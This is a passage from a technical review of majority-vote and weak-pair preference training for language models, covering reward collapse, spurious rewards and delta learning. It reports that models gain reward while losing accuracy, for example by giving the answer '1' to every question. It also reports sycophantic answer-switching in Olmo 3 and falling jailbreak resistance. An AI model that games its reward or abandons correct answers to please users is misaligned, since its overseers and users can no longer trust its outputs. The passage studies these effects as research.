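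Better formatting and shorter responses may explain another part of the gains. Before training, Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B solved 25.9% of the easiest MATH-500 problems but 36.3% of those at the middle level. Its responses to the easiest problems averaged 2,339 tokens, with a limit of 3,072. After TTRL on those problems, it solved 71.2% of them in an average of 624 tokens. A model that does worse on easy problems than on harder ones is probably losing answers for a reason other than difficulty, such as failing to stop. The habit of stopping carries over between questions, and a model can learn it even from a wrong majority label. On the hardest level, accuracy rose by 17 points, compared with 45 on the easiest.

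### Spurious rewards and contamination

The most serious objection is that Qwen models improve under almost any reward. Shao, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Spurious Rewards*, trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on DeepScaleR with several rewards and tested it on MATH-500. Accuracy rose by 29.1 points with gold labels, 27.1 with majority labels and 21.4 with rewards assigned by coin toss. In another run, they kept only questions whose majority answer was wrong and rewarded only that answer, and accuracy still rose by 24.1 points. Correct labels on other questions can't have caused this gain, because the training set had none.

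Shao and colleagues attribute much of this to what they call code reasoning, in which the model writes Python code as part of its solution without running it. Before training, 65% of the model's responses contained code. Responses with code were correct 61% of the time, compared with 28% for those without (one of the paper's tables gives 35%). Training with spurious rewards raised the share with code to over 90%. Without any training, making the model begin each response with "Let's solve this using Python" raised accuracy from 49.4% to 64.4%.

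Random rewards can have this effect because of a detail of GRPO. The algorithm clips updates, so it stops rewarding increases in a token's probability beyond a set ratio, typically 1.2 times the old value. A token with a probability of 0.85 can't reach that limit, since 1.2 × 0.85 is more than 1. Shao and colleagues show that clipping therefore makes likely behavior more likely on average, even with uninformative rewards. Without clipping, runs with random rewards sometimes improved and sometimes got worse.

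Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning or Memorization?*, blame contamination, the presence of test questions in the training data. Given the first 60% of a MATH-500 problem, Qwen2.5-Math-7B reproduced the rest exactly in 54.6% of cases, compared with 3.8% for Llama-3.1-8B. On a benchmark published after the model, its completion rate was zero. Wu and colleagues then generated arithmetic problems that no model could have seen. Correct rewards produced steady gains on these, while random rewards and wrong majority labels produced at most small, unstable ones. They didn't test ordinary majority labels, which mix correct and wrong answers, so the result doesn't contradict the batch-level account, but it does make gains on MATH-500 weak evidence for that account. They also report similar memorization in Qwen3, the family that Wilson and colleagues trained. Some of the 13 repaired majorities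 could therefore be answers that the model had memorized and learned to retrieve. Wilson and colleagues found very little overlap between DeepScaleR and MATH-500 among the hardest problems, but this doesn't rule out overlap with the pretraining data. Training the same model with random rewards would help to distinguish the explanations.

The starting accuracy can also be misleading. The untrained Qwen2.5-Math-7B handles its official chat template badly, and Wu and colleagues found that much of the model's apparent gain on MATH-500 disappears when the baseline is the untrained model's accuracy without that template. Chandak, Goel and Prabhu argue that a trained model should at least beat an untrained one that has a few worked examples in its prompt.

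Zuo and colleagues added tests on other model families in response to *Spurious Rewards*. The table shows accuracy before and after TTRL.

| Model | AIME 2024 | AMC | MATH-500 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 12.9 → 40.2 | 35.6 → 68.1 | 46.7 → 83.4 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 4.6 → 10.0 | 23.3 → 32.3 | 48.6 → 63.7 |
| Mistral-Nemo-Instruct | 0.8 → 0 | 15.4 → 24.8 | 40.8 → 51.0 |
| DeepSeek-Math-7B-Instruct | 1.9 → 2.5 | 16.3 → 22.9 | 42.3 → 52.4 |

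The gains outside the Qwen family are smaller but still substantial on AMC and MATH-500. However, Shao and colleagues also ran TTRL and often found no improvement on Llama and OLMo models. The two groups used different settings, which may explain the disagreement. The models that clearly outperformed their initial majority answers were also Qwen2.5-Math models. Sharpening alone might explain the other gains in the table.

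Researchers haven't settled why spurious rewards work. *Checking the Checkers* (2026), a review of noisy rewards, lists clipping, contamination and the general strength of the model as competing explanations and considers the question open. *Exploration vs Exploitation* (2025) attributes the effect of clipped random-reward training mainly to changes in entropy (how varied the model's outputs are). In *Probe with Participation Trophies* (2026), training OLMo-2 with random rewards gave sharply different results depending on whether strings of random tokens came with mathematics instructions, which suggests that the prompt can bring out useful behavior for random updates to reinforce. This dispute affects the gradient comparisons less than the training results, because the comparisons measure agreement with the gold update directly and include two Llama models.

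### What carries over to preference pairs

Nobody in this group of studies repeated the gradient comparison with DPO, so the following is an inference from the loss. For question i, let d_i be the gradient of the correct response's log-probability minus that of the wrong response's. At zero margin, a correctly ordered pair moves the model by (β/2)d_i and a reversed pair by −(β/2)d_i. If each pair is reversed independently with probability e, the expected update from N questions is

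$$\frac{\beta}{2}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\big[(1-e)\,d_i - e\,d_i\big] = (1-2e)\,\frac{\beta}{2}\sum_{i=1}^{N} d_i.$$

This is the same factor as for random flips in GRPO. With 20% of pairs reversed, the expected update keeps its direction and 60% of its length, and the random deviations average out over a large batch. At e = ½ the expected update is zero. DPO has no clipping step, so labels assigned by coin toss shouldn't produce the bias they produce in GRPO. However, ScPO's extra likelihood term doesn't cancel, because it raises the probability of whichever response is labeled as chosen.

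The calculation is exact only at zero margin. Wang and colleagues reset the reference model at every step of their online DPO, which keeps training close to that point. ScPO makes ten passes over fixed pairs, so its margins grow and its labels become outdated. For a pair with margin m, the factor ½(1 − 2e) becomes

$$(1-e)\,\sigma(-\beta m) - e\,\sigma(\beta m) = 1-e-\sigma(\beta m).$$

With e = 0.2 and β = 0.5, the expected push reaches zero at a margin of about 2.8. Above that, it shrinks the margin on average.

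Independence is the more doubtful assumption. With many samples, the vote reverses nearly every pair on questions with a wrong majority and almost none elsewhere. The errors then cancel only if those on different questions have no common direction, which Wilson and colleagues tested only for GRPO. A reversed pair may also do more harm than a wrong label does in GRPO, because it pushes the model in exactly the opposite direction from the correct pair, while a wrong label still lowers the probability of the other wrong answers.

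ScPO could also introduce a shared direction even where the majority is correct, because it always rejects the least frequent answer, while a pair from gold labels can reject any wrong one. Rare answers may share features, such as unusual length, broken formatting or an uncommon method. If so, ScPO would teach the model to avoid those features on every question, whether or not they indicate a mistake. The random vote's corrected cosine of 0.961 suggests that a general preference for frequent answers causes a fairly small deviation. It is unknown whether the deviation is equally small for pairs of the most and least frequent answers, but anyone with gold labels for a batch of questions could measure it the same way.

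## How a frequent wrong answer becomes more frequent

Each round of training makes a wrong majority answer more common, unless training on other questions corrects it, as it sometimes can. Suppose the model answers 96 to the restaurant question slightly more often than 108. Most samples will contain more responses ending in 96 than in 108, so a response ending in 96 becomes the chosen one, and DPO raises its probability relative to a response ending in 108. In the next round, the model answers 96 more often, and 96 wins the vote by a larger margin. Liao and colleagues describe the same cycle in reinforcement learning on votes, and add that a model becomes harder to correct once it has settled on the wrong answer.

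### Three rounds on one question

The table model gives an idea of how fast this can go. Take a question with two possible answers, set β to 0.5, and let one more sampled response settle each comparison, as before. Training then cubes both shares and rescales them. If every round samples from the latest model and also uses it as the new reference, the log-odds of the correct answer triple each time. In general, after t rounds,

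$$\log\frac{p_t}{1-p_t} = \left(1+\frac{1}{\beta}\right)^{t}\log\frac{p_0}{1-p_0}.$$

The table follows a question on which the correct answer starts with a share of 0.45.

| Rounds completed | Share of the correct answer | Chance that a vote over nine responses is wrong | Chance that at least one of nine is correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.45 | 62% | over 99% |
| 1 | 0.35 | 82% | 98% |
| 2 | 0.14 | 99.6% | 75% |
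| 3 | 0.004 | nearly 100% | 4% |

After one round, the correct answer wins about one majority vote in five, so chance in sampling can still affect which answer is preferred. After three, it hardly ever appears, so it is rarely available even as a rejected response. A much smaller initial lead for the wrong answer only delays this decline. If the correct answer starts with a share of 0.49, its share falls to 0.25 after three rounds and 0.04 after four.

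Resetting the reference speeds up the loop but isn't its only cause. If the developer samples from the latest model but keeps the original one as the reference, the correct share still falls to 0.35, then 0.20, then 0.05 over three rounds. With a fixed reference and β above 1, the loop stops early. At β = 2, for example, the correct share settles at about 0.40.

### More samples and a rising reward

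Collecting more votes makes this worse. Suppose a vote over nine responses settles each comparison, instead of a single response. The correct answer wins 38% of these votes instead of 45%, and one round of training lowers its share to 0.23 instead of 0.35. With 65 responses per vote, it falls to 0.05. (If the correct answer starts at 0.55, the same change helps it just as much.)

With 32 responses and the shares in the table, Wang and colleagues' bound on sampling variation implies that the chance of the vote producing a wrong label is at least 15% before training, 74% after one round and over 99.9% after two.

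In reinforcement learning on votes, the average reward on a question is roughly the vote share of the majority answer. On the question in the table, the reward rises throughout training, from 0.55 to 0.65, 0.86 and 0.996. Accuracy on this question equals one minus the reward, whereas it would equal the reward if the majority answer were correct. The reward curve looks the same in both cases, so a developer who sees only the reward cannot tell them apart.

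If every question changed independently in this way, average accuracy would end at the untrained model's majority accuracy, which is usually higher than its single-sample accuracy. Accuracy can fall far below its starting point only if the set contains many questions on which the correct answer is slightly less frequent than the most frequent wrong answer, or if errors spread from one question to another.

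### Unanimous answers on competition problems

Wang and colleagues recorded this loop when they trained Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct for 240 passes over the 30 problems of AIME 2025. The majority labels were almost all wrong throughout, yet the average vote share of the most frequent answer climbed towards 100% while accuracy fell to zero. All four methods they compared collapsed on these problems: their own version of online DPO, reinforcement learning on majority votes, a variant that exchanges votes between paraphrases of a question, and one that rewards the model for being certain.

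The model's answers clearly became more consistent here without becoming more correct. However, accuracy could not have fallen much, because it started at 0.8%, or about eight correct responses out of 960.

Ye, Zhang and colleagues (2026) report a similar case in *Don't Peek at the Answer*, where they trained Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct with GRPO on majority votes for 30 passes over each test set. On AIME 2024, a single response was correct 6.88% of the time before training, and 16 attempts per problem produced a correct answer to seven of the 30 problems. After training, the model solved two problems on every attempt and the other 28 on none, so its score was 6.67% with either one attempt or 16. Training had barely changed single-response accuracy but had eliminated the correct minority answers.

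This model's average score across five benchmarks fell from 36.92 to 35.09, which Ye and colleagues cite as evidence that it converged on wrong answers. But that score combines two measures, and it fell because the share of problems solved at least once in several attempts dropped from 46.3% to 37.0%. The average accuracy of single responses rose from 27.6% to 33.2%.

Collapse is also unusual. Across five models and six benchmarks, Wang and colleagues' online DPO method raised accuracy in 27 of 30 cases. The two models that collapsed on AIME 2025 both started below 1% accuracy. Reinforcement learning on votes raised accuracy in 23 cases and collapsed in three.

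Some declines are too large to result from the loop acting on each question separately. On the mathematics questions of MMLU-Pro, reinforcement learning on votes cut the accuracy of Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct from 39.5% to 10.9%. Sharpening could cause this drop only if the correct answer had been a close second on most questions. The model may instead have learned to choose the same letter every time, which would score about 10% because MMLU-Pro offers up to ten options per question. This is a conjecture, but Ye and colleagues observed a collapse of exactly this type.

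### One answer to every question

One experiment used GRPO on majority votes to train Qwen3-1.7B-Base on 7,500 problems from MATH, with eight responses per problem. By the end of training, nearly every response gave the final answer 1, whatever the problem. The accuracy of the sampled responses fell from 44.0% to 2.4%. About 2.4% of the problems do have the answer 1, so the model was right only on those. Meanwhile, the average reward rose from 1.354 to 1.996. The maximum appears to be 2, with one point for agreeing with the majority and one for a readable answer.

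In one response, a model trained on votes had to add the positions of two vertical asymptotes. It solved the quadratic correctly, found −2/3 and −1, and added them to get −5/3. It then wrote that the answer was 1, so its correct reasoning no longer determined its final answer.

Ye and colleagues attribute this to parameters that affect the final answer on every question. In their simplified model, each possible answer k has a logit

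$$\ell_k(x) = w_k^{\top}h(x) + b_k,$$

where h(x) is the model's internal state just before it writes the answer to question x. The bias b_k does not depend on the question. When k wins a vote, GRPO raises b_k, which makes k more likely everywhere, and it can then win votes on questions where it used to be rare. To take an invented case, raising the bias of "1" by 4 increases a share of 5% to 74% on every question where it started at 5%.

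The usual penalty for moving away from the reference model does little to prevent this, because it adds up changes over all the tokens in a response. A model that changes only its final answer is penalized for a few tokens, rather than the hundreds involved in changing its reasoning. If the probability of "1" rises from 5% to nearly 100%, the divergence at that token is log 20, or about 3. Ye and colleagues multiply this divergence by 0.005, so the penalty is about 0.015, compared with a possible reward of 1 for agreeing with the majority.

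The researchers' measurements fit this account. During majority-vote training, divergence from the reference model rose steeply on the answer tokens and much more slowly on the reasoning. The researchers also varied how much of the reward gradient reached the answer tokens. Training was stable with none or a quarter of it, but accuracy gradually declined with half and collapsed quickly with three quarters. These results are stronger evidence than the accompanying proof, which shows that giving the same answer to every question is a stable state but not that training must reach it. The proof assumes that one answer already wins more votes across the batch than any other. GRPO lowers the bias toward that answer on questions where it is in the minority, which may cancel the increase from questions where it is in the majority.

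Once all responses to a question agree, GRPO has no differences in reward to learn from, and DPO has no pair of different answers. Both methods can therefore get stuck in the collapsed state. DPO could also widen the margin by changing only the answer tokens, since the margin is a sum over tokens too. The GRPO measurements don't show whether DPO does this under majority labels.

Qwen3-1.7B-Base is also one of the models for which Wilson and colleagues found that majority labels and gold labels produce updates in almost the same direction. That finding concerned an early stage of training. The collapse happened in a run of about 350 updates, so agreement at the start doesn't guarantee that training stays stable.

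### Fine-tuning on consensus answers about charts

In *When Does Consensus Mean Correctness?*, Khanbayov and Kurban (2026) used supervised fine-tuning, with no rejected responses or repeated rounds. They drew the same data in eight visual styles and asked Qwen2.5-VL-7B, which takes images as well as text, the same question about each drawing. They used the most frequent of the eight answers as the training label. They trained the model on 250 questions about five types of chart and tested it on 100 questions about two others, pie charts and charts with logarithmic axes.

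In five runs, majority accuracy on the new chart types fell by 10.4 to 27.2 points, and accuracy with a single drawing fell by 8.4 to 18.8. On the chart types used in training, majority accuracy fell in every run, by 3.6 to 21.2 points, while accuracy with a single drawing fell in three runs and rose by a point or less in the other two.

The loop can't explain these results, because the developers labeled the questions only once. Sharpening can't explain them either, because moving probability towards the majority should have raised accuracy. Across all seven chart types, the untrained model's majority answers were correct 70.1% of the time, compared with 64.4% for its answers to single drawings. Since majority accuracy fell, many of the most frequent answers must have changed. Khanbayov and Kurban claim that training on consensus increases agreement without changing the most frequent answer,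 and they cite their Proposition 4 in support. But that proposition doesn't cover training. It states that with enough drawings, the observed vote share approaches the true probability of the most frequent answer, whether or not that answer is correct.

Wrong labels may still have contributed to the decline. The majority was often wrong on scatter plots, one of the training types, and before fine-tuning the model answered only 20–32% of those questions correctly. Fine-tuning reduced this to 0–6% on two of the three generated datasets but made little difference on the third. Fine-tuning a model on 250 short answers could also damage it regardless of their quality. Repeating the fine-tuning with gold labels would separate the two causes. Kaya and colleagues had earlier fine-tuned on consensus answers about altered natural images and reported gains on nine benchmarks, so consensus labels don't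 always cause a decline.

### When the loop is likely to take hold

Harder questions give the loop more wrong majorities to start from, but low initial accuracy alone is a poor predictor of whether training will fail. Liao and colleagues measured Qwen3-4B's accuracy on AIME 2024 at 0.0% before training and 36.4% after reinforcement learning on votes. A score of zero may only mean that the answers were unreadable or unfinished. It matters more whether the correct answer is the most frequent readable answer, or can become so through training on other questions.

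Training on other questions is less likely to help if many of them share an error, such as the answer 1, because each wrong vote then makes the next more likely. Small sets are risky because they provide few other questions to learn from and the model trains on each wrong label many times. Training on AIME 2025 combined a small set with extremely difficult problems and 240 passes, and Wang and colleagues didn't vary these factors separately, so we can't tell from their result which one mattered most. Models can also collapse on larger sets, as Qwen3-1.7B-Base did on 7,500 problems.

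The length of training has a clearer effect. Ye and colleagues found that majority-vote training with GRPO typically raised accuracy early and lowered it later. When they trained Qwen3-14B-Base for ten passes over the MATH problems, its accuracy on held-out problems rose from 76.3% to 79.8%, then fell to 75.1% by the end. Smaller models were more likely to collapse late in training. In *Can Large Reasoning Models Self-Train?*, by contrast, Qwen3-14B-Base stayed stable on MATH and collapsed only on the DAPO problems, so the training settings and the questions probably both affect when the decline begins. Wang and colleagues cite *How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?* (He and colleagues, 2026) as another paper documenting such failures.

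Taking more responses per question didn't help in another test by Ye and colleagues. They used a version of GRPO that rewards answers in proportion to their vote share and leaves the answer tokens out of the update. With 8, 16 and 64 responses per question, the average score across their benchmarks was 34.4%, 34.7% and 34.4%. Training with 64 took five times as long as with 8. The differences in score are too small to support their interpretation of the drop at 64, which is that larger samples strengthen wrong majorities.

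Most of the evidence on collapse comes from reinforcement learning with hundreds of updates. ScPO ran for only two or three rounds, so it provides little information about what would happen over twenty.

### Warning signs that need no gold labels

The developer can always see the reward and the vote shares, but both can also be high when training succeeds. For example, Wang and colleagues raised the accuracy of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on AIME 2024 from 12.2% to 20.0%, both with online DPO and with reinforcement learning on votes. Since 20.0% is exactly six problems out of 30, the trained model probably answered each problem the same way almost every time. Successful training therefore also tends to end in near-unanimous votes.

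Comparing answers across questions is more informative. In the runs by Ye and colleagues, the number of different final answers in a batch dropped rapidly as accuracy collapsed, until the model gave the same answer to every problem in the batch. Unrelated mathematics problems should have many different answers, so a single shared answer is an almost certain sign of failure. But the drop coincided with the loss of accuracy, so it may come too late to prevent damage. Comparing across questions also can't detect a model that has settled on a different wrong answer to each question, as can happen on AIME.

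The total divergence from the reference model is less useful. In the majority-vote runs, it stayed low even as accuracy approached zero, because most of the change was in the answer tokens. Measuring the divergence on those tokens separately would have revealed the problem, but there is no established threshold for it, and a model that learns correct answers also has to change those tokens.

A developer might instead trust only answers with a high vote share. Khanbayov and Kurban give a condition under which this is safe. Suppose that on every question, the most common wrong answer accounts for at most 1/L of all wrong responses. No wrong answer can then have a vote share above 1/L, so any answer with a higher share must be correct, assuming there are enough votes to measure the shares accurately. The threshold is one half if L is 2, but if all wrong responses can agree, L is 1 and no vote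 share is high enough.

On questions where the majority was wrong, the median L estimated with gold labels was between 1.33 and 1.50 for the three models. These values correspond to thresholds of 75% and 67%. But half of the wrong majorities were more concentrated than the median, so some would pass even these thresholds.

Training also makes any such threshold outdated. Suppose a wrong answer has a share of 0.45, the correct one 0.35 and another wrong one 0.20. The most common wrong answer accounts for 0.45/0.65 of the wrong responses, so the threshold for this question is 0.69. After two rounds of sharpening at β = 0.5, the same wrong answer has a share of 0.91. This is above the old threshold but below the threshold recalculated from the new shares, which is over 0.99.

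In the chart experiment, agreement became a worse guide to correctness on the chart types used for training. AUROC, the probability that a correct majority answer has a higher vote share than a wrong one, fell by between 0.014 and 0.124. On the new chart types it rose by between 0.009 and 0.100, even though accuracy fell. The rise means that vote shares separated correct answers from wrong ones better than before, although Khanbayov and Kurban interpret it as growing confidence in worse answers.

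A small set of gold labels can show directly when accuracy starts to fall. For methods that collapsed late, Ye and colleagues reported the checkpoint with the best accuracy on labeled validation problems. Qwen3-1.7B-Base averaged 24.0% across nine benchmarks before majority-vote training and 32.6% at that checkpoint.

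## Pairs ordered by a weak signal other than votes

A label from outside the model avoids the loop in which a wrong majority answer reinforces itself, and it can still be easy to produce. For example, a developer can have a larger and a smaller language model answer each question, and mark the larger model's response as chosen without checking either response. In *The Delta Learning Hypothesis*, Geng, Ivison and colleagues (2025) found that such pairs can improve a third model, even one already as good as the larger one. They call the two models that write the responses teachers and the model being trained the student.

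They hypothesize that preference training can work through the quality gap between the chosen and rejected responses, which they call the delta. Fine-tuning on the chosen response alone instead pulls the student towards that response's quality, which makes the student worse if it is already better than that.

### How two worse answers can help

The table model shows how this can happen. Suppose that on the restaurant question the student gives the answer 96 more often than the correct answer, 108, and that both teachers are worse than the student (all the numbers are invented).

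| Final answer | Student before | Larger teacher | Smaller teacher | Larger ÷ smaller | Student after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 108 (correct) | 0.35 | 0.30 | 0.15 | 2.00 | 0.72 |
| 96 | 0.45 | 0.40 | 0.40 | 1.00 | 0.23 |
| 90 | 0.20 | 0.30 | 0.45 | 0.67 | 0.05 |

Let p_a, ℓ_a and s_a be the probabilities that the student, the larger teacher and the smaller teacher give to answer a. If a pair contains answers a and b, the odds that a came from the larger teacher, and is therefore the chosen one, are ℓ_a s_b to ℓ_b s_a. Over many pairs, the DPO loss is lowest when β times the margin equals the logarithm of these odds, so

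$$\pi_a \propto p_a\left(\frac{\ell_a}{s_a}\right)^{1/\beta}.$$

With β = 0.5, training multiplies each of the student's shares by the square of the ratio in the table and rescales the results. The correct answer rises from 35% to 72%, although neither teacher gives it more than 30% of the time and the larger teacher's majority answer is wrong. Both teachers answer 96 equally often, so that error cancels in the ratio. A student that imitated the larger teacher would give the correct answer only 30% of the time.

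The effect of training on an answer depends on the ratio of the larger teacher's probability of giving it to the smaller teacher's. If the larger teacher were more likely than the smaller one to drop the appetizer, training could make the answer 96 more common. *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization* (Blank, Ying and colleagues, 2026) uses the same ratio for whole responses, and its logarithm is the reward that best accounts for labels of this kind.

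### Experiments with weak responses

Geng and colleagues started from UltraFeedback, a public set of preference pairs, removed all responses from models about as strong as Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct or stronger, and trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on the remaining pairs. In another experiment, they used the 8B model's own responses to 50,000 prompts as the chosen responses and the 3B model's as the rejected ones. The table gives average scores over eight benchmarks of knowledge, mathematics, reasoning, coding and instruction following.

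| Training of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | Average score |
|---|---|
| None | 63.9 |
| DPO on the weak UltraFeedback pairs | 64.5 |
| Fine-tuning on the chosen responses from those pairs | 56.1 |
| DPO, own responses over the 3B model's | 64.3 |
| DPO, the 3B model's responses over its own | 63.2 |
| Fine-tuning on its own responses | 62.7 |

In the UltraFeedback experiment, only the responses were weak. GPT-4, a much stronger model, had scored them, so the order of each pair contained information from a strong judge. The comparison with the 3B model has no such judge, and none of the chosen responses is better than what the student can already write. This makes it the better test of the hypothesis, but its gain of only 0.4 points could be largely due to variation between runs. The loss of 0.7 points with the order reversed is some evidence that the direction of the gap matters.

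Geng and colleagues got larger gains with a full post-training recipe. Tülu 3 is an open recipe in which GPT-4o scores responses from many models, some with over 70 billion parameters, at a cost of about $10,000. They kept its prompts and starting model, Tülu-3-8B-SFT, but took every chosen response from one small model and every rejected response from the next smaller model in the same family.

| Preference data | Average of 11 benchmarks | GSM8K | GSM8K score of the larger teacher |
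|---|---|---|---|
| None | 57.2 | 76.0 | |
| Qwen 2.5 1.5B over 0.5B | 59.3 | 79.8 | 66.2 |
| Llama 3.2 3B over 1B | 61.1 | 81.5 | 75.7 |
| Qwen 2.5 3B over 1.5B | 63.4 | 83.4 | 77.7 |
| Original Tülu 3 pairs | 63.0 | 84.2 | |

The best small pair matched the original data. Its 0.4-point lead means little because Geng and colleagues took the best of five random seeds for that set-up, as the developers of Tülu 3 had done for theirs. Geng and colleagues also had GPT-4o judge the same pairs, and it agreed with the order by size 80.5% of the time. Training on GPT-4o's labels gave an average of 62.9, so correcting the other fifth of the labels brought no overall benefit.

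The student may have made some of these gains by learning from a teacher that was already better at the task. Qwen 2.5 3B has about the same average score as the student, but it scores 63.1 on MATH, where the student starts at 31.2 and ends at 42.6. The GSM8K result for the 1.5B model is better evidence that a student can surpass its teachers, because the student improved by almost four points from pairs in which the better teacher scored ten points below it.

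### How large the gap has to be

To vary the gap, Geng and colleagues built 21 datasets from all pairs of seven Qwen 2.5 models, from 0.5 to 72 billion parameters, and had GPT-4o rate samples of each model's responses from 1 to 5. The student's average score rose as the gap widened to about 0.55 points on this scale, then levelled off. The original Tülu 3 pairs fit the same pattern. This helps explain why the small models did as well. Their chosen responses had a lower average rating (3.98, compared with 4.44), but the gap in both datasets was already past the point where widening it helps.

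The quality of the chosen response still mattered at the low end. Pairs with Qwen 1.5B as the larger teacher gave a smaller improvement than their gap would predict, presumably because that model is much weaker than the student. Once the chosen responses were about as good as the student's own, better ones added little. DPO with chosen responses from the 3B model even beat fine-tuning on responses from the 72B model. (The student had already been through fine-tuning on strong responses, so more of the same may have had less to offer.)

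Two positive gaps, 72B over 32B and 72B over 14B, made the student worse. In both runs, the chosen and rejected responses both lost probability, an effect Razin and colleagues describe as likelihood displacement. Geng and colleagues suspect that this is especially harmful when both responses are much better than anything the student writes, because training then suppresses good behavior. They leave open which properties of a gap, apart from its size, make it useful.

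### The theorem

Geng and colleagues also prove, in a simplified setting, that a student can learn from two teachers worse than itself. Each input x is a vector of d independent, normally distributed numbers, and its correct label is 1 if its inner product with a fixed vector θ* is at least zero, and 0 otherwise. The student and both teachers label inputs by the same rule, but each uses its own vector in place of θ*. A model's accuracy therefore depends only on the angle between its vector and θ*.

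For each input, the teacher θ_c supplies the chosen label y_c and the less accurate teacher θ_r supplies the rejected label y_r. The student gives label 1 the probability σ(⟨θ, x⟩), and training raises log p(y_c) − log p(y_r). The gradient of log p(y) is (y − σ(⟨θ, x⟩))x, so the student's own prediction cancels in the difference and leaves (y_c − y_r)x. Inputs on which the teachers agree have no effect, whether the teachers are right or wrong. Averaged over all inputs, the update is proportional to

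$$v = \frac{\theta_c}{\lVert\theta_c\rVert} - \frac{\theta_r}{\lVert\theta_r\rVert}.$$

In an invented four-dimensional example, the correct direction θ* is (1, 0, 0, 0), so any nonzero value outside the first coordinate is error. The teachers are (0.6, 0.8, 0, 0) and (0.3, 0.8, 0.52, 0), which makes them about 70% and 60% accurate. Both have the same error of 0.8 in the second coordinate, so subtracting the weaker teacher from the stronger one cancels it and leaves (0.3, 0, −0.52, 0). A student at (0.8, 0, 0, 0.6) is 79.5% accurate, and adding half of this difference raises its accuracy to 80.8%.

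The difference still contains an error of −0.52 that the teachers don't share. That error does limited damage here because it is perpendicular to the student's own. If the student were at (0.8, 0, −0.6, 0), the same step would reinforce its error and lower its accuracy to 76.6%. The general condition for the first small step to help is

$$(a_c-a_r)(1-a_0^2) \;>\; a_0\,\langle e_0,\; e_c-e_r\rangle,$$

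where a_0, a_c and a_r are the cosines of the student and the two teachers with θ*, and e_0, e_c and e_r are the parts of their unit vectors perpendicular to θ*. The left side is the useful signal, which grows with the gap between the teachers and shrinks as the student approaches perfection. The right side measures how far the teachers' remaining errors line up with the student's.

Two random directions in a space with many dimensions are almost perpendicular, so if the teachers' errors are random, the right side is usually close to zero. For a student with 80% accuracy and teachers with 70% and 60%, Geng and colleagues calculate that at least 90% of random teacher pairs satisfy the condition in more than 2,000 dimensions.

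Real teachers are not random draws, because language models learn from much the same text. A larger teacher and the student may share a popular misconception that the smaller teacher never learned. Training on the pair then pushes the student towards the misconception, and extra dimensions do not prevent this. The proof also requires training to stop in time. In the example, the student falls below its initial accuracy after moving by more than 1.23 times the difference, and its accuracy would eventually drop to 67%. Finally, the loss in the proof lacks DPO's reference model and the coefficient that shrinks as the margin grows. The improvement guaranteed by the proof keeps growing with the gap, whereas the improvement found in language models plateaus.

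### Three headings over two

The same mechanism can amplify an unwanted difference. In another experiment, Geng and colleagues defined quality as the number of bold headings in a response. When asked to include bold sections, Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct wrote 5.9 on average. They then trained it on responses with exact numbers of headings.

| Training | Headings per response afterwards |
|---|---|
| None | 5.9 |
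| Fine-tuning on responses with three | 4.4 |
| DPO, three over two | 81.1 |
| DPO, two over three | 1.1 |
| DPO, three over three | 6.1 |

After training on pairs that preferred three headings to two, the model put nearly every word in bold. No training response had more than three headings, but a general shift towards more headings widens the margin on every pair, and with hard labels the loss keeps falling as the margin grows. Fine-tuning can also overshoot, though by less. Training on responses with nine headings led to responses with 24.6 on average.

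The unwanted result in this experiment was easy to see, but training on pairs from two fixed teachers may also reinforce any other consistent difference between them, including differences that no one has measured. Resistance to jailbreaks (prompts written to get around a model's safety training) may be an example. It fell from 90.1 to 74.7 when the pairs ranked Qwen 3B over Qwen 1.5B, and Geng and colleagues suggest this is because the 3B teacher is itself easier to jailbreak. That can't be the full explanation, because resistance also fell to 82.0 with Llama 3B over Llama 1B, even though the larger Llama teacher is the more resistant one, and to 79.1 with the original Tülu 3 pairs.

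### Olmo 3 and sycophancy

*Olmo 3* (2025), the technical report on a family of open models, describes training on both size-ordered pairs and pairs ordered by a GPT judge, and finds that the two kinds improve different skills. According to Blank and colleagues, the preference data for the 7B model include 125,000 pairs that prefer a response from Qwen3-32B over one from Qwen3-0.6B, 125,000 judged pairs from a pool of 23 models, and 10,000 multi-turn conversations.

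Blank and colleagues tested this model for sycophantic agreement, which here means abandoning a correct answer when the user objects. They asked it 1,000 multiple-choice questions, challenged each correct answer with 11 different prompts such as "Are you sure?", and counted how often it switched to a wrong one. The rate was 12% before the DPO stage and 32% after. Training on the size-ordered pairs alone gave 35%, and swapping the chosen and rejected responses in those pairs gave 0.6%. Judged pairs alone produced less than half the increase that the full mixture did.

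Qwen3-32B gives in 22.5 times as often as Qwen3-0.6B. Across 15 students trained on different teacher pairs, the log ratio of the two teachers' rates explained 76% of the variance in how often the students gave in. Six other contrastive losses had at least as strong an effect as DPO. Fine-tuning on the chosen responses alone had less than half the effect, so most of the effect seems to come from the contrast between chosen and rejected responses.

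This result is troubling because the data contain no obvious examples of sycophancy. Only 11 pairs in the mixture involve a user correcting a fact, and in those the user is asking for a reasonable update. When exactly one response in a pair endorsed a false premise, it was chosen only 10.6% of the time. A reader checking pairs one by one would conclude that the data discourage sycophancy. Removing the 60,000 pairs that a data-attribution method ranked as most responsible didn't help. The student may be picking up sycophancy as it learns to resemble the larger teacher in general, but the experiments don't identify the mechanism.

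### Style as a shortcut

Curci, Simonazzi and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring the Limits of the Delta Learning Hypothesis*, argue that fixed teacher pairs have this problem by construction. Take any stylistic feature, such as a bulleted list, and let c and r be the shares of the larger and the smaller teacher's responses that contain it. Someone who sees only this feature and guesses which response is the chosen one will be right with probability

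$$\tfrac12 + \tfrac12\,|c - r|.$$

If the shares are 70% and 20%, the guess is right 75% of the time, and collecting more pairs from the same teachers doesn't change this. On GSM8K questions, a simple classifier using only formatting could separate chosen from rejected responses perfectly for one teacher pair. For another, it ranked a chosen response above a rejected one 83% of the time.

Their training results are much worse than those of Geng and colleagues. OLMo2-1B-SFT gained 4.80 points on average from judged pairs of responses from many models, but lost 0.14 points when the pairs came from two fixed teachers. Students trained on the fixed-teacher pairs also learned to order their training pairs much more accurately than students trained on judged pairs, but their benchmark scores did not improve to match. This would be expected if they were learning style.

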